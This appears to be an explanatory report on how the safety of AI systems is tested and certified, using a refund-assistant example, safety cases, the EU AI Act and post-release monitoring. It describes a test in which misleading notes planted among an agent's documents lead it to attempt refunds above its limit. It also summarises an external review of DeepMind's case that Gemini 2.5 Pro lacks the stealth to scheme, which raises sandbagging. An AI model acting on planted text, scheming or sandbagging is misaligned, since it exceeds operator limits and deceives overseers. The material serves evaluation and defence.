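Models that write sentences are harder to certify, because two different replies may mean the same thing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that answer in text about images. An additional classifier compares the answers, and the guarantee depends on a bound on that classifier's error rate. The paper also reports that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be enough, with little loss. However, the certificate still covers only small changes to one input, and none of these methods comes close to certifying a whole conversation with a customer who can write anything.

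### A deterministic check outside the model

The retailer can get a much stronger guarantee about payments by taking the decision away from the model. The assistant can request a payment, but a server determines whether to make it. The server looks up the order, adds the requested amount to any earlier refunds, and refuses if the total is over $100. If it checked each request separately, the assistant could pay out $400 in four instalments of $100.

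This check is ordinary code, so the retailer can test it as software. If order totals run in whole cents up to $10,000 and orders are at most 365 days old, there are 366 million combinations. A computer that checks a million a second can try them all in about six minutes. The retailer could then certify that this function never approves more than $100 for an order. To certify the claim about real payments, the retailer would also have to review the surrounding system and confirm that every payment goes through the server and that the assistant cannot edit the order records.

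The assistant can still write "I'll refund you $400" when no payment will follow. The retailer could filter out any reply containing an amount over $100, but the filter would miss vague promises and block harmless mentions of such amounts, so the assistant's promises still need an evaluation.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, works through a similar refund agent. Srivastava invented all the counts to illustrate the method, and nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. In the example, testers plant misleading notes among the agent's documents, and in 3 of 20 scenarios the agent tries to make a refund above its limit. The testers then force such requests through to the server, whatever the model would have done:

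| Test of the server | Over-limit refunds completed | Two-sided 95% interval | Verdict against a 10% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 0 of 25 | 0 to 13.7% | Unresolved |
| Retest by an independent team, after the developers add a separate authorisation service | 0 of 60 | 0 to 6.0% | Supported |

The 13.7% and 6.0% figures are the upper limits of two-sided intervals. One-sided bounds, the kind used for the retailer's clean run, would be 11.3% and 4.9% and lead to the same verdicts.

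Forcing the failure makes testing efficient because testers don't have to wait for the model to misbehave to see whether the server stops it. But 6.0% is a weak bound for a few lines of code. It comes from treating the server as a black box, whereas the exhaustive test supports a far stronger claim about the server's logic. Forced attempts are more useful for finding problems outside that logic, such as a wrong setting or an outage that makes the server approve everything. Srivastava recommends repeating them during partial outages and under heavy load.

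### Joining different kinds of evidence

The retailer now has an exhaustive software test and a statistical bound, which it can't simply add together. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers combine such evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular context. The main claim is broken into smaller ones, with evidence for each and an explanation of why they together establish the main claim.

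Suppose the retailer's main claim is that the assistant is safe enough for a one-month trial with 5% of its customers:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The server never approves more than $100 for an order | Exhaustive test and code review | Another route to payment |
| The assistant promises more than $100 in under 1% of conversations like the scenarios | 300 passes | A scorer that misses vague promises |
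| Real conversations resemble the scenarios | Comparison with last month's chats | A change in what customers ask |
| The retailer can afford the remaining mistakes | Its accounts | Promises much larger than $400 |

The trial would include about 50,000 conversations. If every claim holds, the assistant makes at most about 500 forbidden promises, and honouring them all at $400 each would cost $200,000. The argument depends on every row. For example, if real conversations do not resemble the scenarios, the limit of 500 has no basis, however thoroughly the retailer tested its server.

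Sometimes the numbers can be multiplied. Suppose the assistant also never attempted a payment over $100 in the 300 trials, which limits such attempts to 0.99% of conversations. If at most 6.0% of attempts get past the server, as in Srivastava's example, over-limit payments occur in at most

$$0.0099 \times 0.060 \approx 0.0006$$

or 0.06% of conversations. The first bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and the second up to 2.5%, so the combined confidence is at least 92.5%. This works only if the forced attempts resemble the ones the assistant would make.

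Multiplying failure rates is wrong when safeguards can fail for the same reason, like the milestones that depended on the same weak password. In Srivastava's example, two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time could both fail up to 10% of the time, while multiplying gives 2%.

Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI. Aircraft engineers specify a system before they build it, analyse how each part could fail, and can mostly rely on their conclusions until the design changes. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, and often have no agreed correct answers to test it against. Adding indirect evidence, such as a developer's good record, helps less than one might hope, as Littlewood and Strigini found for ordinary software.

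### An outside review of a safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument had two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a top human expert.
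2. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which they spent about four person-months trying to show that the safety case's argument failed. The reviewers praised the argument's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but raised several objections.

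The reviewers first questioned whether the argument was valid. DeepMind had argued that stealth is necessary for severe harm because people under normal oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers gave two counterexamples in which nobody involved needed stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves used as a financial threshold for severe harm.

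They had to choose a threshold because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The scope of the case was also unclear. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a small research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify whether the tested system included the tools and long-term memory the model might have when in use.

The reviewers assessed the strength of the evidence in terms of likelihood ratios but gave no figures, because the inputs would have been too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. They reached the same judgement about situational awareness. They considered the situational awareness tests narrow and the stealth tests less independent than their number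 suggested.

The reviewers' broadest objection was that behavioural tests of a black box cannot by themselves justify a decision when the possible harm is this great. For example, DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. They also wanted evidence about the company's development process and its oversight, as safety regulators expect in aviation and medicine.

DeepMind played a small part in the review. One of its researchers clarified the main claim before the project began, and the company could comment on a draft. In the original case, DeepMind had already listed some weaknesses and called them important, but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither measured those risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

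The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. That standard is harsh for a research paper, but it is right for anyone who wants to rely on the conclusion. The objection about generalizing from test tasks to deployment would apply to most AI evaluations.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires testing of high-risk systems. These include software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A refund assistant probably doesn't count as high-risk.

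In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose before they put it on the market. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The law therefore accepts statistical evidence, but it doesn't specify a failure rate, confidence level or number of trials.

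These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Authorities will presume that a system complies with the law if it meets an official harmonised standard. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management.

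Separate duties already apply to the most powerful general-purpose models. *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires their developers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, try to provoke failures, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that developers should carry out these evaluations particularly before the first release, and may use internal or independent testers.

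A voluntary code of practice goes further by requiring developers to use qualified outside evaluators, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe or they cannot find evaluators after a reasonable effort (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). Following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

### A proposal to certify a failure rate

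Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set and publish the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then have to use a statistical tool to show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate is no higher than the published rate.

The tool starts with an input that the network handles correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, the tool uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer.

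Suppose confidence averages 20% over 1,000 copies, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the network makes a mistake when confidence exceeds 50%. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve exceeds it about once in 3.5 million times. The 1,000 passes alone would support a bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 330. The estimate of 1 in 3.5 million assumes that the bell curve still holds far beyond any value in the sample.

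The tool's estimates were within 1% of the true answer on networks with 300 neurons, where researchers could calculate that answer. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But agreement on small networks provides little evidence about extremely rare failures in large ones.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several weaknesses. With language models and random typing mistakes, the values often don't follow a bell curve, even after a mathematical adjustment. The tool's estimates were still close in two checks (in one, 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%), but it could not issue a formal certificate. Random alterations may also miss a narrow but catastrophic weak spot. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. The final step relies on Hoeffding's inequality and can reject systems that are safe enough. Their main example,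 an automatic braking system, illustrates the procedure but does not test a real vehicle.

The first half of the proposal is more useful. A regulator could set a maximum failure rate and let developers demonstrate compliance with the exact binomial method, which works from counts of passes and failures and does not assume a normal distribution. The regulator would have to accept that testing alone cannot show a failure rate below one in a billion.

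### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a system after release can provide evidence about how it performs with customers whom earlier tests couldn't include. *Article 72* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform for as long as they are in use. *Recital 155* gives the reasons for this, which include correcting problems quickly and learning from experience.

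If the retailer's staff read 300 randomly chosen conversations a day and find no forbidden promise in 30 days, the 9,000 passes give an upper bound of 0.033% on that month's failure rate, about 30 times lower than the bound from the original suite. More importantly, the new bound describes real conversations, so the retailer doesn't have to assume that its scenarios resemble them or that the assistant behaves the same way in tests. The bound still depends on the staff recognising forbidden promises when they read them.

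Monitoring also catches changes in the assistant's failure rate. If an update raised the rate to 0.5%, the staff would have a 78% chance of seeing a forbidden promise on the first day and a 95% chance by the end of the second. By then the assistant would have made about 330 forbidden promises. Waiting for complaints would probably take longer, because a customer who receives a generous promise has no reason to complain until the retailer refuses to pay.

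Finding a failure helps only if somebody can act in time. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring detects a failure, *t* the chance that staff then intervene in time, and *c* the chance that a timely intervention prevents the harm. Srivastava gives the share of the original harm that remains as

$$1 - d\,t\,c$$

If the retailer detects 80% of forbidden promises, reaches half of those customers before they rely on the promise, and resolves 90% of those cases, then 64% of the harm remains. The formula is valid only if the failures the retailer misses are no worse than the ones it catches. When a single failure does irreversible damage within seconds, *t* may be close to zero, and even perfect detection would not help the first victim.

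The monitoring itself needs testing. In Srivastava's example, staff intervene in time in all ten drills, but the 95% interval for their success rate extends down to 69.2%.

Srivastava also proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. Under the suggested rules, a tiny change to the agent's instructions affects none of the evidence, a minor model update requires testers to repeat the over-limit test, and a major update cancels that test's result. Cancelling the result seems too strict if the server works independently of the model. The rules may also be too lenient about small changes, since they do not yet account for how these add up.
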